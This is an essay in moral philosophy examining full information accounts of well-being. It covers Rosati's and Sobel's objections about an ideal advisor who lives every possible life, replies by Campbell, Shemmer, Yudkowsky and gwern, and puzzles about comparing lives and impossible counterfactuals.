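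Beaulieu argues, against Rosati, that the changes full information would make to what a person cares about are beneficial. Many of them surely would be. Someone who has lived as a nurse and a patient, for example, may stop caring about trivial slights. But a theorist who uses the advisor to define what benefits a person can't simply call the changes beneficial, and needs another way to identify the beneficial ones. The accuracy of the advisor's forecast can't identify them in the convent case, because the forecast is accurate at every value of *w*.

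Another of Beaulieu's arguments may help more. Rosati objected that full information accounts identify a person with her current motives, even though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu proposes counting those ideals among her motives. A timid woman who wishes she were braver already has a view about how she would like to change, and an advisor could consult it. If she has always hoped to find a faith, the advisor has a reason to give the nun's viewpoint more weight. But many people have no ideal that bears on the choice, and living as a nun could change the ideals of those who do.

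Rosati doubts that a suitable final viewpoint exists. Norlin discusses the example of a person choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati doesn't prove this and shows only that trying to imagine such a person leads to vexing problems. That seems right, since plenty of people have moved from one outlook to a very different one and still have firm preferences. But those preferences don't help much if a slightly different history would have reversed them.

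### Comparing two lives at a time

Campbell has a method for turning the advisor's memories into a ranking. The advisor compares every life with every other, going back into them as often as she needs. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one for each tie and none for each loss. Ten lives need only 45 comparisons, so the advisor doesn't have to go through the more than three million possible orders.

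The points for ties solve a particular problem. Suppose that the advisor can't tell lives X and Y apart, or Y and Z, but can tell that X is better than Z. In the same way, a person may be unable to taste the difference between one spoonful of sugar and one and a quarter, or between one and a quarter and one and a half, and still notice the difference between one and one and a half. Treating each tie as exact equality would lead to a contradiction, because X and Z would then have to be equal too. The scores are:

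| Life | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

The totals put Y between X and Z, which is probably where it belongs, although she couldn't distinguish it from either. Campbell thinks a rough ranking is enough. People trust their comparisons of meals and films, and his advisor is in a far better position than they are. If two lives are so close that even she can't separate them after many attempts, he sees no point in asking for more precision.

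That is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands exact scores, but Sobel's objection was about bias, which repetition doesn't generally remove. Repeating the comparison will help if the advisor sometimes forgets a good summer and sometimes a bad one, because her mistakes will tend to cancel out. But if her final viewpoint makes every memory of the convent look slightly foolish, she will make the same mistake each time. Also, the nun preferred her life by 50 points and the doctor preferred hers by 30, so a tie between the two lives wouldn't mean that an ideal judge had found them almost equal.

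Campbell discusses an obtuse judge, who has a bias of this sort. The judge is wholly absorbed in each life while he lives it, but he is obtuse again every time he wakes up. Campbell replies that living so many lives would gradually make the judge less obtuse, since obtuseness presumably comes from being unable to imagine how others see things. He adds that the judge's own traits play no part while he is inside a life, so they could distort only his memory of it, and an ideal memory and repeated comparisons should correct that. The first reply is plausible for obtuseness, but it wouldn't work for a trait that experience tends to strengthen, such as cynicism.

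Campbell has less to worry about here than Railton or Brandt because his advisor judges how satisfying each life felt rather than which life she would want the person to have. He keeps the two apart because the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and he hopes that most of us, if idealised, wouldn't want that life for ourselves. On his view, how satisfying a life felt is settled before the advisor looks at it, so any judge who had the same experiences should reach the same ranking. Campbell remarks that even a lab rat might be able to make the comparison by pressing levers.

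On those terms his reply to Sobel is quite strong. But he is defending an account of how good a life is from the inside, and he says the ranking could exist without the advisor. A full information theorist can't say this so easily. Even Railton, who thinks the advisor's wish reflects facts about the person, needs the wish to pick out which facts matter. If felt satisfaction picked them out instead, his theory would become a form of hedonism.

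If the theorist applies the scoring to what the advisor wants, it may not produce a ranking. Suppose she recalls two lives at a time and prefers the convent to the hospital, the hospital to the island, and the island to the convent. This could happen if each pair of memories brought out a different side of her. Each life wins once and loses once, so each gets two points. The totals look like a three-way tie between equally good lives, although she had a clear preference every time. Felt satisfaction can't produce a circle like this if, as Campbell assumes, every life has a place on a single scale.

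### Would the advisor stay sane?

Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the advisor mad. At the fifth step she remembers dying of old age, of cancer at thirty and in several car crashes. She remembers mourning husbands who are strangers to her in other lives, and raising children who in most lives were never born. If these memories leave her deranged, her wishes for the actual person are worth nothing.

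This is speculation, since nobody has observed such an advisor. People do live with memories of very different lives, as refugees and religious converts do, and most of them stay sane. But they remember only one or two earlier ways of living, which they left gradually, while the advisor would gain memories of hundreds at once. Sobel's objection also doesn't require that madness be certain. The theory is supposed to say what is good for everybody, so it has a problem if the process would derange even some people.

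A theorist can stipulate that the advisor stays sane. These theories already stipulate that she makes no errors of reasoning, and sanity seems a modest addition. crazy88's post discusses the resulting worry that living many lives might drive mad any advisor similar enough to the person to serve as a standard for her good, while an advisor who could stay sane might be too different from the person.

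How serious this is depends on what has to change to keep the advisor sane. If she only needs to organise her memories better, so that she doesn't confuse one husband with another, she can do so without becoming a different sort of person. But suppose the actual woman grieves deeply, and the memory of burying eleven children in different lives would destroy her. To survive it, the advisor would have to grieve less. She would then probably underrate how much it matters to this woman not to lose a child. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel argues that the limitations these theories idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition at stake, that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

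A theorist could try to spare the advisor instead of toughening her. She could recover the memories slowly, over as many years as she needed, though the order in which they returned might affect her. Or she could use Campbell's pairwise method, recovering only two lives at a time and forgetting both before the next pair. She would never have to remember more than two deaths at once, and she could probably keep her own temperament. But she would never have all the lives in mind together, so she could not find out whether her preferences were circular.

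## How much would the advisor have to hold in mind, and would it still speak for the person?

The advisor would need to hold more than two lives in mind to check that her preferences don't run in a circle. How she must hold them in mind depends on which of four tasks the theory gives her.

The advisor has to keep every life fully in memory until she gives her verdict. She also has to recall the lives accurately, which is harder, because even an intact memory can be distorted when she recalls it. She then has to compare them, and some theories also seem to require that she be vividly aware of all of them at once.

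An advisor could do some of these tasks without being able to do others. Suppose a woman has forty years of diaries in her attic. The diaries store a great deal, but she may not recall an old summer accurately when she reads about it. She may, for example, smile at an entry she wrote in despair. She can compare two summers by reading one volume and then the other, but she can't feel all forty summers at once, however much storage space she has.

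Campbell's proposed method of ranking lives in pairs uses storage, recall and comparison, but the advisor never has to be aware of everything at once. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes a "birds-eye point of view" that does seem to require such awareness.

### Firth's observer and Hare's archangel

Moral philosophers had already accepted demands like these for judges of right and wrong. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an action right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer knows all the non-ethical facts. If he had to know the ethical facts too, his reactions couldn't explain what makes an action right.

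The observer is also "omnipercipient", meaning that he can picture all the facts, and the consequences of every possible action, as vividly as if he were watching them. Omniscience alone doesn't guarantee this, because someone can know how many people died in a famine without picturing any of them. Firth's observer pictures everything at once, so Firth accepts the most demanding of the four tasks.

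Hare, who argued that nobody can fully know another person's suffering without wanting it to stop, imagined a judge he called the archangel. According to the web page *R.M. Hare*, archangels have "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses", and decide what to do by applying the utilitarian principle directly. Ordinary people often have to rely on simpler rules. If Hare was right about suffering, an archangel deciding whether to close a hospital would acquire a matching wish for every wish he fully represented to himself, and thousands of these might conflict. Hare thought the archangel could weigh them by their strength.

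Neither judge has to be anyone in particular. Firth wanted his observer to be disinterested and dispassionate, so removing the observer's personal attachments only makes him a better judge. An ideal advisor is qualified to advise a person because she is a version of that person. If taking in all the information destroys her attachments, it is no longer clear why she should be the advisor rather than some other well-informed stranger.

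### How many lives are there?

Suppose a woman faces forty choices in her life, each with two options, and any combination is possible. The table shows how quickly the advisor's work grows with the number of choices. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many lives are open to a real person.

| Two-way choices | Possible lives | Years to live them in turn, at 80 years each | Comparisons to find the best | Comparisons of every pair |
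| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 81,920 | 1,023 | 523,776 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 84 million | about 1 million | 550 billion |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 88 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |

Eighty-eight trillion years is more than 6,000 times the age of the universe. The advisor could save time by returning to each fork and living only the new branch, so that she never relives the years that several lives share. If the choices came every two years from birth, this would take about 4.4 trillion years, which is still more than 300 times the age of the universe.

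To find the best life, the advisor can compare two lives, keep the winner, and compare it with the next, so she needs one comparison fewer than there are lives. But this works only if her preferences don't run in a circle. If they do, as they might with the convent, the hospital and the island, whichever of the three she considers last will win. To be sure there are no such circles, she would have to compare every pair of lives, and there are about 6 × 10²³ pairs, roughly the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon.

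The real number of lives could be smaller, because some choices remove others. For example, someone who never marries doesn't have to decide whether to divorce. The number could also be much larger, because many choices have more than two options, and luck and other people's decisions affect how a life goes.

In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer gwern says that one of Loeb's complaints about full information theories is that learning enough would take lifetimes. Gwern replies that problems for us needn't be problems for a sufficiently powerful agent. This seems right about the amount of information, since Railton gave his advisor unlimited powers of thought, and such an advisor could hold a trillion lives in mind as easily as ten.

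Gwern also considers a limit that extra memory wouldn't remove. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If lives were programs and goodness were such a property, an advisor who was also a program couldn't judge them all. Gwern thinks this proves too much, because it would count equally against any ethical theory. A simpler reply is that the theorem depends on programs that may never stop. Human lives do end, so an advisor with enough time could run any of them to its end.

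### When one point of view excludes another

Rosati's first argument doesn't depend on the number of lives, and would apply even if there were only two. She starts from choices such as the one between a secular and a religious life, or between a life that develops a person's intellect and one that develops her empathy. Each choice would make her a different sort of person, with different loves and hates. Shemmer, who finds the same argument in Sobel, summarises it roughly like this:

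1. To be fully informed, a person must know how events would feel to her in each of the lives open to her.
2. She can know this only by experiencing the events from the point of view she would have in each life.
3. To decide which life is best, she must compare these experiences, so she must occupy all the points of view at once.
4. Some of the points of view conflict, and nobody can occupy two conflicting points of view at once.
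5. Therefore, nobody can be fully informed in the way the theory requires.

Shemmer says that the original arguments are more nuanced than this, but he thinks that they succeed against the theory in its usual form.

Suppose a woman could become either a tenants' organiser or a mediator. A landlord tells her he is evicting a family because he is behind on his mortgage. As a mediator, she would feel sorry for him and look for a compromise. As an organiser, she would hear every word and be unmoved, because part of her outlook is that a landlord's money troubles don't excuse an eviction. If his troubles began to move her, she would no longer have quite the same outlook. Even with more memory, she couldn't be both moved and unmoved by the same speech at the same time.

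The third step is the weakest. Campbell's point about comparing ice creams holds even when one experience excludes the other. A well-known drawing can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Nobody sees both animals at once, but anyone who has seen it both ways can say which is the better likeness. People can also represent a point of view without sharing it. A chess player works out what her opponent wants to do next, and how badly he wants to do it, while wanting him to fail. Similarly, an advisor could represent what the organiser notices, what she ignores and how angry she gets, without being an organiser at the time.

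People rarely judge an outlook while they are absorbed in it. During an eviction, the organiser isn't wondering whether organising is a good life for her, but she might the following Sunday, once she has some distance from it. If stepping back from an outlook made people unfit to judge it, hardly anyone could judge their own life.

A defender of Rosati could reply that representing an outlook isn't the same as appreciating it. The advisor may know that the landlord's troubles don't matter to the organiser, but those troubles will still either matter to the advisor or not. This brings back Sobel's problem about the advisor's final viewpoint, which accurate memories can't settle.

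But this conclusion is weaker than Rosati's, because it doesn't show that full information is incoherent. If being vividly aware of a life means being moved by it as the person living it would be, an advisor can't be vividly aware of all the lives together if any two conflict. If it only means representing the life accurately, including how it feels, nothing in the argument rules out being vividly aware of them all. Firth's omnipercipient observer only needs to picture the facts, and pictures of different facts don't exclude one another as conflicting motivations do.

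Complete information would also not settle which set of preferences to use, the problem that parenthood raised. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines a woman considering marriage. If she marries, she will prefer being unmarried, and if she stays unmarried, she will prefer being married. She already knows this, but which life is better for her still depends on which set of preferences is used.

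A reader of gwern's post, torekp, suggests that when some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. Perhaps a good theory of well-being leaves some lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads unclassified. This is a sensible view of the organiser and the mediator. But if many of life's biggest choices were between incomparable lives, the theory would offer little guidance in the cases where people most want help.

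### Why the advisor's wishes should count

In her second argument, Rosati grants that a fully informed advisor is possible, and asks why the actual person should care what the advisor wants. She is asking whether the advisor has normative authority, the standing that makes the advisor's wishes count as reasons for that person.

In simple cases, the advisor's authority is easy to explain. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged, then learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The wish disappears, but nobody would say that alien values had replaced the person's own. He still wants justice and has only corrected a mistake about which man was the accused.

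Norlin (1995) illustrates Rosati's argument with a harder case, a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults and failures. To know how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor has to empathise with them, but the woman herself may have very little empathy. With that empathy, the advisor may want her to be gentler, but the woman may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

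Such a woman could say that the advisor is, in the words Shemmer quotes from Rosati, "not really her". Rosati doesn't rely only on this complaint. She accepts that the advisor needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense. The informed standpoint's verdicts can still have authority for someone if that standpoint addresses the worries that made her want a wider view.

But Rosati also worries that the process that produces the advisor changes so much that the person can't be sure it won't introduce traits she would find repugnant. For example, an advisor who has had thousands of close friends in different lives may come to regard any one friend as replaceable. The theory requires the advisor to know everything and reason well, but that doesn't guarantee she will still be loyal, so someone who values loyalty above almost everything has a reason not to trust her.

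Rosati's argument relies on the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. She doesn't already have to want everything her advisor recommends, but the fact that her advisor wants it for her should matter to her when she considers it in what Rosati calls "ordinary optimal conditions", when she isn't distressed and has the information available to her. Norlin treats whether real people would care what their advisors wanted as an empirical question and doesn't pursue it. It is partly empirical, but people's reactions might depend on how the question is put. The woman may be more willing to listen to "a version of you who knows what your friends feel" than to "a version of you with somebody else's feelings", even though both descriptions are true.

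One response is to reject the claim about well-being. Rosati defends a version of it on which nothing can be good for a person in itself unless she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for this version and finds that none succeeds. Campbell gives a possible counterexample. Suppose something forces an addict to give up his addiction. It doesn't seem absurd to say that he is better off, perhaps because he has regained his dignity or autonomy, even if he will never be able to appreciate the change. Campbell adds that full information might not change the addict's mind either.

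This response is more useful to critics of full information theories than to defenders, who usually want a person's good to depend on her own concerns. If she can benefit from things she could never care about, there is much less reason to consult an informed version of her rather than a list of good things.

### Can the advisor allow for the difference?

A better reply is that Railton's advisor forms her wishes with the actual person's situation in mind. Shemmer describes a labourer with little education whose advisor has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The advisor may long to tackle another theorem, but she need not want the labourer to try one, since she knows he would only be bored and confused.

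The same reply helps with the woman who criticises her friends. Suppose she hates eating alone and doesn't understand why people have stopped inviting her to dinner. Her advisor can want her to be gentler so that she will have company, which she already wants. The advisor needed empathy to discover the problem, but the advice doesn't depend on the woman having that empathy too.

So Railton can explain how a very different advisor could give suitable advice, but he can't guarantee that she will. Shemmer compares the advisor to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish is about the neighbour, but it serves John. An advisor might similarly want leisure for herself and hard work for the actual person. We would then conclude that the advisor had a perverse wish, not that hard work was good for the person.

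The advisor could adjust her wishes by leaving out whatever the person wouldn't enjoy. For example, she may have learned to love expensive wine but wouldn't recommend it to someone who can't tell it from cheap wine. Shemmer objects that this relies on the notion of pleasure, which desire theories are supposed to help explain. The objection is less serious for a theorist who has an independent account of pleasure, but he would still need to give the advisor a reason to care about the person's pleasure.

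Beaulieu thinks counting people's ideals among their motives lets the theory address what kind of person to be. Suppose the tactless woman sometimes lies awake wishing she were kinder. Her empathetic advisor is then close to the person she would like to become. This gives her a reason to listen that the chocolate-hater, who has no wish to love chocolate, lacks.

This seems right, but it gives the advisor authority only over people with suitable ideals. Another woman might be just as tactless but proud of it, because she admires people who say what they think and regards sympathy as a weakness. If we count her ideals among her motives, the empathetic advisor would seem even more alien to her.

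The theorist could say that this woman's ideals are misinformed, and that only the ideals she would have if fully informed should count. But those are the advisor's ideals, so appealing to them doesn't answer her question of why the advisor's concerns should matter to her. Using a person's present ideals avoids this problem, but a boy of fifteen may have taken an ideal of toughness from films, and nobody would want that to determine what is good for him. Most people's ideals are probably informed enough to give the advisor some guidance, but not enough to settle every choice.

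### Advice that the person could accept

Shemmer proposes that the advisor shouldn't give any advice that the actual person couldn't, even in principle, reasonably accept. The person can accept advice without understanding its justification, provided there could be somebody he reasonably trusts who would understand it, as a patient may trust a doctor about a drug. Shemmer argues that without this requirement, the advisor would be imposing her will rather than giving advice. The requirement protects a minimal kind of autonomy, though Shemmer allows the advisor to recommend giving up some autonomy if she can justify the loss.

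Shemmer arrives at this by asking what exactly Railton's advisor wants. Suppose a man who dislikes bitter lemonade is about to drink a glass of it because he thinks it is gin. If his advisor wants him to suddenly lose the desire to drink it, with no explanation, she wants a change that makes no sense to him. If she imagines that he knows everything she knows, she is considering a copy of herself instead of him. So Shemmer has her imagine that the man learns what she wants for him, and asks what it would then be rational for him to desire.

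This version handles many cases well. If the glass contains petrol, the man could in principle check, and he already wants to stay alive. It also handles an advisor who becomes religious after learning all the facts. If the facts permit her conversion but don't require it, she may still want the actual man to convert too. But it could be unreasonable for him to adopt a faith just because an informed version of him did, so she shouldn't advise it.

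The requirement becomes much more controversial when the advisor relies on taste. In another of Shemmer's examples, a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer claims that the advisor can't justify recommending vanilla unless it serves a goal the man already has or should have. Eating vanilla caused her to prefer it, but Shemmer doesn't think that gives anyone else a reason to prefer it. The obvious objection is that the man would prefer vanilla too if he tried it. Shemmer replies that on a desire theory, a preference makes something good for the person who has it, and the man doesn't yet prefer vanilla.

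Shemmer accepts that his version of the theory clashes with what people ordinarily think is good for them, and concludes that we have to give up either those intuitions or the desire theory. But, as with pineapple, the man may already want to eat things he would enjoy. Shemmer says that appealing to a standing desire for pleasure would be circular, because the desire theory is meant to explain what pleasure is. This circularity seems avoidable, because a theorist could say that someone likes a taste if he wants it to continue while he is having it, without mentioning well-being or pleasure. The advisor could then justify vanilla as a means to something the man wants now.

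Shemmer raises a second difficulty about experience, which would remain even then. Suppose the man once felt a particular kind of delight and wants to feel it again. His advisor eats a mango and reports that it gives the same delight. The man has the right goal, but Shemmer doubts that anyone could publicly verify that the two delights are the same.

This is especially awkward for the experiential model. If living the lives teaches the advisor things that no description could convey, she can't fully explain her advice to someone who has lived only one of them. He would have to take her word for it. That may be reasonable if she recommends a mango, since he risks little by trying one and can soon find out whether she was right. If she tells him to leave his wife and join a monastery, he has much more to lose, and the only other people who could check her reasons are those who have lived both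 lives as he would.

### Would a superior self think the person better off dead?

Sobel also worries that an advisor who has known what it is like to be nearly perfect might judge ordinary life so limited that the person would be better off dead. The post that crazy88 co-wrote compares this advisor to someone imagining life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. He may say he would rather die, mainly because of how much he would lose. But the person living the ordinary life hasn't lost anything, and she may enjoy her garden and her grandchildren.

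We can't simply forbid the advisor to recommend death. As crazy88's post points out, death may sometimes be good for a person, for instance if the rest of her life would be nothing but agony. The advisor has to be able to recommend it in those cases without recommending it to everybody.

Yudkowsky replies that the objection confuses how large a loss feels with how good a life is. He appeals to prospect theory, an account of choice on which people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from where they currently stand. Losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains of the same size please. Suppose that 0 marks the point below which a life isn't worth living, an ordinary woman's life is at 30, and her advisor is at 100. If losses count double, the advisor will experience a drop to the woman's level like this:

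> felt loss = 2 × (30 − 100) = −140

But the woman's life is still at 30, well above 0. If it improved to 40, she would feel a gain of 10, though her advisor would still see a life at 40 as a terrible decline. The −140 measures how painful it would be to move from one life to the other, and the woman isn't making that move.

Yudkowsky has a reason for removing such reactions that doesn't depend on Sobel's case. Evaluations that depend on a person's starting point are already inconsistent, and experimenters can use them to produce circular preferences. Someone living on the island may refuse to trade it for the city because of what he would lose, and may refuse the opposite trade if he starts in the city. To get a consistent set of values from him, we would have to convert his feelings about gains and losses into judgments of the outcomes themselves. Yudkowsky would then give the idealised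 judge an accurate model of the original person, so that it predicted her reactions instead of assuming they would match its own. It would see that modest improvements could feel to her like large and joyful gains.

This is a good reply to the version of the objection that depends on felt loss. It also fits the dialysis study, since the healthy people who expected to be miserable may have been thinking mostly about what they would have to give up.

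Another commenter on crazy88's post suggests that an advisor who found human life so limited would want to raise the person to the advisor's own level, not kill her. The advisor would presumably prefer this if it were possible. But the theory is supposed to identify what is good for people given the options they actually have, which don't include a superhuman mind.

Yudkowsky's reply is less effective if the advisor's standards have changed. Suppose that in several of her lives she was a great composer, and she now believes that a life without serious music isn't worth living. She judges the bus driver's life by itself, not as a drop from her own, and gives it a score below zero. Removing her aversion to losses wouldn't change that score. To change it, the theorist would have to make her judge by what the bus driver cares about, which has never included music.

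## Does it matter that nobody could meet these demands?

A woman who is thinking of entering a convent can't live a trillion other lives before she decides. Someone who raises this as an objection may mean that she can't do what her ideal advisor does, that she will never find out what the advisor would want for her, or that no such advisor could exist, so there is nothing to find out. A theory of what is good for her could be true even if the first two points are right, but the third would be a much more serious problem for it.

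### Standards and methods

Act utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if no alternative would have better consequences. Critics have long objected that nobody can work out all the consequences before acting. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) replied that these critics confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for deciding what to do. Philosophers now usually call the account a standard and the method a decision procedure.

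Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish version of the paper, sets out the objections in detail. Someone who stops beside a drowning man to compare the results of helping with the results of walking on has, in effect, decided not to help. Calculating is also an act, so a person choosing between A and B has a third option, C, which is to calculate which is better. To decide whether to do C, she would need another calculation, D, and so on forever. Bales takes these difficulties seriously, but he thinks they count only against calculating as a method. The right act may always be the one with the best consequences, even if estimating consequences is a hopeless way to find it.

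He gives a deliberately trivial example of the gap. All and only right acts have the property of being right, which is true but doesn't help a Frenchman in wartime England decide whether he may turn up the heating.

Railton relied on the same distinction two years before he introduced A+. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) asks whether consequentialist theories defeat themselves by estranging people from their own feelings and commitments. He describes a "sophisticated" consequentialist, who is committed to living in whatever way actually has the best results, but not to any particular way of making decisions. She can visit a sick friend out of affection without calculating anything. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, groups this view with Hare's account of archangels and ordinary people.

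A full information theorist can give the same answer. He can say what makes a life good for the woman without telling her to choose as her advisor would. The advisor might even want her to stop wondering what an advisor would say, since the wondering takes up years of her life.

A standard that nobody can apply directly can still bear on people's choices. LessWrong's *Law-thinking* describes how people judge their rough methods by how well the results match such a standard. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route past thirty houses. There are more than 10³² orders in which to visit them, so she can't check them all. She uses a rule of thumb, such as always driving to the nearest house she hasn't yet visited. She can test the rule on six houses by checking all 720 orders and seeing how much longer its route is than the shortest one. This comparison helps her decide whether to trust the rule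 on her full round, where she can't find the shortest route by checking every order.

For small choices, psychologists can test methods of prediction against something like an advisor's verdict. The speed-dating experiment tested two ways of predicting how much each woman would enjoy a date by checking the predictions against how much she did enjoy it. Nobody can run that test on whole lives, because each person lives only one. The standard can guide someone choosing a career only if methods that work for dates and ice cream also work for careers.

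### How much a partly informed person can know

The woman will never hear her advisor's verdict directly. So the theory can give her the reassurance that Railton has in mind only if knowing more usually brings her closer to what she would want if she knew everything.

Whether this matters depends on what she doesn't yet know. Suppose that what she has learned so far gives the convent a lead of 30 points over a career in medicine, and that each fact she is missing would move the lead by 2 points, up or down. With 100 facts missing, the lead could fall by 200, so she can't rule out a reversal. But if the facts are independent and each is equally likely to favour either life, they will mostly cancel out. The typical total shift is then 2 × √100, or 20 points.

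| Facts still missing | Typical total shift | Chance that medicine ends up ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 points | 7% |
| 400 | 40 points | 23% |
| 10,000 | 200 points | 44% |

A person's present preference is good evidence of the verdict she would reach with all the facts if she is missing only a hundred small ones, but it is almost worthless as evidence if she is missing ten thousand.

It can be worthless much sooner if the missing facts aren't independent. Perhaps all hundred depend on whether she would come to love silence. Then they will all change the lead in the same direction, so it will rise or fall by 200 points and the 30 she started with will hardly matter. Paul's examples are like this. Nearly everything a childless woman doesn't know about parenthood depends on how she would feel about her child.

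Adding up points also assumes that each fact has a separate effect, which isn't always true. Ten warm letters from nuns give someone good evidence about a convent until she learns that the prioress dictated them. Learning one true fact can also move someone further from the verdict she would reach if she knew all the facts. A patient who is willing to have an operation may refuse it after learning that it kills one patient in ten. If she also learned that the disease kills half of those who go without the operation, she would be willing again.

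Nobody can promise that more information is always better. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, claims only that satisfying well-informed preferences *tends* to leave people better off than satisfying ill-informed ones. He writes mainly about economists, who have to judge people's preferences from outside, and lists some evidence they use. Eye-tracking can show whether a person looked at all the options, and factual questions can show whether she understood them. Economists can also find out whether she would make the same choice again.

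Checks like these are good at exposing a preference that rests on a mistake, but less good at showing whether some further fact would overturn it. A record of how her preference has responded to new information would be better evidence. If she has stayed at the convent for a month and talked to women who left it, and still wants to join about as much as before, a reversal is less likely than if she had changed her mind every week. She could still be wrong, particularly if the people she learned from were all similar.

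The theory could still be true even if nobody could meet its demands. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, though nobody will ever know it. But a woman who worries that she knows too little about convents wanted more from the theory than a fact nobody can know.

### Superhuman advisors and impossible ones

No human being can remember a trillion lives, but we can still reason about someone who could. For example, no human being can run a mile in ten seconds, but a woman who could would certainly win the Olympic 1,500 metres. It is pointless, however, to ask what a married bachelor would do, because being one is logically impossible.

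The advisor's enormous memory, long working life and steady nerves are beyond us, but like the runner's speed, they involve no contradiction. Rosati's objection about conflicting points of view is more serious because it likens the advisor to the married bachelor. If the theory required someone to be both moved and unmoved by the same plea at the same time, greater intelligence would not make that possible.

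An impossible advisor would do more damage than one might expect. Full information accounts rely on conditionals about what a person would want if she were informed. On the standard account of such conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, they work roughly like this:

"If P were true, Q would be true" is true if and only if, among the possible situations where P is true, Q is true in all those most like the actual one.

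If P is impossible, there is no situation in which P holds and Q fails, so the conditional counts as true whatever Q is. Similarly, because there are no unicorns in Norfolk, it is true that all the unicorns there are asleep, and also true that they are all awake.

Now let P be "A is fully informed", and suppose that this is impossible. Both of the following are then true:

> If A were fully informed, A would want her actual self to enter the convent.
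>
> If A were fully informed, A would want her actual self to stay out of the convent.

Because its advisor is impossible, the full information account implies that entering the convent, staying out of it, and drinking bleach are all good for her. It implies that she should both take and not take every option, rather than giving no advice.

Many philosophers think the standard account is wrong about impossible suppositions. Suppose someone offers a woman either $100 or a sealed box. The box contains $200 if the thousandth decimal digit of pi is even, and nothing if it is odd. The digit is 9, and it could not have been anything else. So on the standard account, it is true that if the digit were even, the box would be empty. This sounds plainly false, since under the terms of the offer the box would contain $200. People who can't work out everything that follows from what they know often have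 to reason about suppositions they don't realize are impossible.

Philosophers such as Daniel Nolan therefore let us consider impossible situations as well as possible ones. We take all the situations in which P is true and ask what happens in those that otherwise differ least from the actual one. Defenders of the standard account, such as Timothy Williamson, reply that the odd conditionals only seem false. He thinks we rely on a rule of thumb that works well for possible suppositions but misleads us about impossible ones.

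If Nolan is right, the theorist avoids the worst result. An advisor with contradictory feelings about a landlord needn't want anyone to drink bleach, so it no longer follows that bleach is good for the woman being advised. But it is still unclear what this advisor would want in the cases that caused the trouble. In the pi example we know to hold the terms of the offer fixed, but we have no equivalent for a woman who could become a tenants' organiser or a mediator. Two impossible advisors could both have contradictory feelings about the landlord, yet one sides with the organiser and the other with the mediator. Neither seems closer to the actual woman, so the theory still doesn't settle which life is better for her.

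### Loeb on the laws of psychology

An ideal advisor might be logically possible but still impossible in a weaker sense. In the post *Against utilitarianism*, gwern discusses Loeb's argument that a superhuman advisor would break the laws of psychology. On gwern's reading, Loeb infers that claims about what this advisor would want are about something impossible. Gwern, a self-described hardcore materialist, rejects the argument because human psychology is only one of many kinds that the laws of physics permit, so a mind that worked differently wouldn't be impossible.

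There is another reason to doubt that the advisor would break any laws. According to *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007), if psychology has laws, they seem to hold only when other things are equal. For example, people will attempt the act they believe is the most efficient way to get what they want, unless they get distracted or have a sudden brain haemorrhage, and nobody can complete the list of exceptions. Remembering a trillion lives looks like one more exception. If so, the laws of psychology don't rule the advisor out, but we can't use them to work out what she would want.

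That is a problem because we rely on those laws to know what people would want. We expect Lonnie to lose his craving for milk because we know how thirsty people respond to that kind of news. The less an advisor resembles an ordinary human being, the weaker this inference becomes.

Gwern's appeal to physics also leaves the theorist with too many advisors. If an engineer added an enormous memory to the woman's brain, there would be many ways to connect it to her desires. Depending on the wiring, remembering ten thousand children could make her dote on the next one or find it boring. Physics permits both advisors. Each starts as this woman and remembers every life accurately, but they may want different things for her. We might have used the laws of human psychology to decide which was really her, but those laws don't cover minds like these.

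### May the judge make mistakes?

Gwern also objects more generally that Sobel's arguments assume an acceptable judge must never err, which would defeat every moral theory. His example is a utilitarian who finds a bomb that will destroy the planet when a certain computer program halts, and who may have no way of telling whether it ever will. Nobody takes this to refute utilitarianism. If we allow the advisor to be wrong sometimes, she can make do with incomplete information and an imperfect memory of the convent.

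Some lives are easy to compare, but a theory meant to define a person's good across all her possible lives must also handle the hard comparisons. One reader of gwern's post thought that comparing lives couldn't be as hard as Sobel made out. He gave the example of Alice and Bob, who each live for a single day. Alice spends hers reading a good book and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons, so Alice plainly has the better life. Someone replied that we can also tell at a glance that a program consisting of the word "halt" will halt, but this doesn't refute Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

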